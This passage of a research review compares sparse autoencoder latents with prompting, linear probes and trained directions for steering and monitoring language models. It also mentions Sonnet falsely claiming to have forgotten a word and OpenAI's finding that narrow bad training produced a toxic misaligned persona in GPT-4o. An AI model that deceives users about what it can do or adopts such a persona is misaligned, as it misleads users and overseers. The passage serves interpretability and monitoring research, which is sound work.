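Templeton and colleagues compared such directions with latents in seven cases, using the same one or two examples of each kind that they had used to find the latent. In two cases, gender bias and agreement, both methods steered about equally well. In the other five (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), only the latent worked. They also couldn't tell what the difference directions represented by reading the text that activated them most.

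The comparison favoured latents because all seven cases were ones where steering with a latent had already succeeded, so none could show a latent failing where the other direction worked. The researchers tuned the strength of the difference directions by hand and judged the results informally. They acknowledged that other methods might do as well or better with more examples.

### Steering and detection with 144 examples

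Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept, half of which contained the concept.

In the detection test, a method had to pick out text containing the concept. Some of the other texts used a word related to the concept in a different sense. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a method ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, the language model followed ordinary instructions while the method tried to bring the concept into its answers. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is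 the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any rating of 0 scores 0. Text therefore scores 0 if it is fluent but ignores the concept, or if it mentions the concept constantly but ignores the instruction.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
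| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not applicable |

Latents chosen by their descriptions did badly on both tests. In detection, this was mostly because the descriptions led to the wrong latent. Using the labelled examples to choose the latent closed about nine tenths of the gap with the best method, but counting words did almost as well as this. Wu and colleagues accept that poor automatic descriptions at least partly explain the result.

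Better selection did not improve steering, however. The gap between detection and steering was even wider for the linear probe, which was among the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer. The trained direction steered far better than either the latents or the probe, so a single direction can steer reasonably well if it is trained for that purpose. Dictionary training does not optimise for the effect on the output.

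Prompting also did better on a larger model, with its average steering score rising from 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter one, while the score for latents stayed at about 0.17. Prompting has an unfair advantage in one sense, because these models were trained to follow instructions, but anyone who wants to steer them can use prompting too.

### A partial recovery for steering

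Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underrated dictionaries. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that users attached to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. For each tag, such as "baseball", they looked for latents that fired often in posts with the tag and rarely in others. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with too little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best tag-latent pairs.

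On Gemma 2 9B, latents from several forums steered about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, had in the earlier benchmark. Prompting still scored higher overall, but latents scored nearly as high on the rating for the concept alone, so the remaining gap seems to be mostly in fluency and following instructions. The researchers call steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production for that reason.

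This is good evidence that some latents do what their labels suggest. Removing the filter for influence on the output made little difference, so latents that matched a tag well usually steered towards it anyway. This seems to conflict with the finding that latents with high input scores steer poorly, though the two studies select latents in different ways. The result is weaker as a rebuttal, because keeping the 50 best pairs is easier than supplying a latent for each of 500 requested concepts, and the comparison with LoRA uses a score from a different set of concepts. The method also needs labelled data, whereas one of the main attractions of a dictionary is that it can be learned without labels.

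As of 2026, researchers can change a model's behaviour through selected latents, but they cannot yet do so reliably with a latent picked by its description. Prompting remains the better choice when a prompt can express the request.

### Probing with scarce, noisy and shifted data

Monitoring is a fairer test for dictionaries in one respect, because a monitor only has to read the activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) looked for conditions in which latents should help. If a concept corresponds to a few latents, a classifier using only those should need less data and be harder to mislead than one using thousands of raw activations.

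The study used 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to checking whether one sentence follows from another. All the probes used Gemma 2 9B's activations on the last token of each text. The dictionary-based probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers on the raw activations.

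The researchers imagined a practitioner who tries all the available methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and only then sees its test score. They asked whether adding dictionary-based probes to those methods raises the test score. If they had compared every dictionary with every baseline on the test data, a method could have come out ahead by luck.

| Condition | Design | Effect of using latents |
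|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | Up to 1,024 balanced examples | Slightly worse on average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted data | 8 datasets with altered test text | Often worse |

For the last two conditions, validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared one dictionary-based probe directly with logistic regression.

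A latent for the phrase "living room" is an example of failure under distribution shift. It detected the phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC was only 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, and it did not fire at all on the French phrase. A monitor built on this latent would have worked very well in English but missed the phrase in French. Absorption can leave similar gaps within English.

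Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for latents by taking each latent's highest activation over the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets. Latents won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2% when both methods used only the last token, but the baseline still used only that token. When the baseline could also combine information from all the tokens, the latents' share of wins fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that promising results for dictionaries repeatedly disappeared in this way once they found a strong baseline.

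Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training data. Linear probes did better than dictionaries and needed little compute. As a result of this and parallel work, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, at least for the time being. Google still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

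These results weaken the case for using a latent as a monitor when labelled examples of the target are available, and a linear probe is the sensible default there. They don't prove that the latents are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a model's true features might help only slightly, because a linear probe can already find a useful direction by itself.

### Concepts nobody specified in advance

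All these comparisons start from a named concept. A dictionary's defenders can reply that its main advantage is finding concepts that nobody thought to name. Templeton and colleagues argue this for Sonnet, and add that a dictionary needs to be trained only once. After that, finding a relevant latent often takes one or two prompts, whereas each new probe needs its own examples.

They illustrate the point with a model trained on the board game Othello. The model represents the board linearly, in terms of the current player's pieces and the opponent's. Researchers first concluded that the representation was not linear because they had looked for features such as "black has a piece here". Unlike a probe for colour, a dictionary does not assume in advance which of the two schemes the model uses.

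In an example closer to safety, a user asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, which is impossible while the word is still in its context. Among the latents active just before the answer, the researchers noticed one for internal conflict, which they say they might not have thought to look for. Clamping this latent to twice its maximum made Sonnet reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget it. But a latent for openness and honesty, which anyone studying deception would try, had the same effect.

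The probing study tests discovery more carefully. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences in a standard dataset of English grammar, including many that the dataset labelled as correct. The researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote contradicted 25% of the labels. Where the two disagreed, the latent matched the vote considerably more often than a logistic regression trained on the original labels did. The latent and the regression had about the same overall accuracy, so the latent must have done worse on the other sentences. Another latent, which separated human from AI-written text, fired mostly on punctuation. This exposed a flaw in the data. The AI-written texts ended in a full stop more often than the human ones.

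In both cases a latent revealed the problem first, but Kantamneni and colleagues then found the same problem with ordinary logistic regression. For example, they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it too responded most to punctuation. The dictionary was convenient but not necessary. It still has the advantage that its latents already have descriptions, and it can separate several cues that a probe would merge into one direction.

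OpenAI's 2025 work on emergent misalignment is a stronger case, and it concerns a production model, GPT-4o. Training GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and the cause is not obvious from the training data. OpenAI's researchers compared latent activations before and after such training and found several latents for misaligned personas. They tested this explanation by steering with the most influential latent, which they called a toxic persona. Steering could produce misaligned answers in the original model and suppress them in the retrained one.

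Results on removing unwanted behaviour are mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues cite Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who found that ablating latents worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data was scarce. They also cite Farrell and colleagues (2024), who found that pinning latents was less effective than other methods at removing knowledge about biological weapons.

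Templeton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had found latents that were plausibly useful for safety, but had not shown that any were. The persona latents are probably the best evidence so far that some are. They helped researchers work out what had gone wrong in a model, which is a narrower use than the standing monitors and reliable controls that the one-layer study anticipated. Once researchers have used a latent to identify what to look for, a probe trained on examples of that behaviour will often be a better monitor than the latent.
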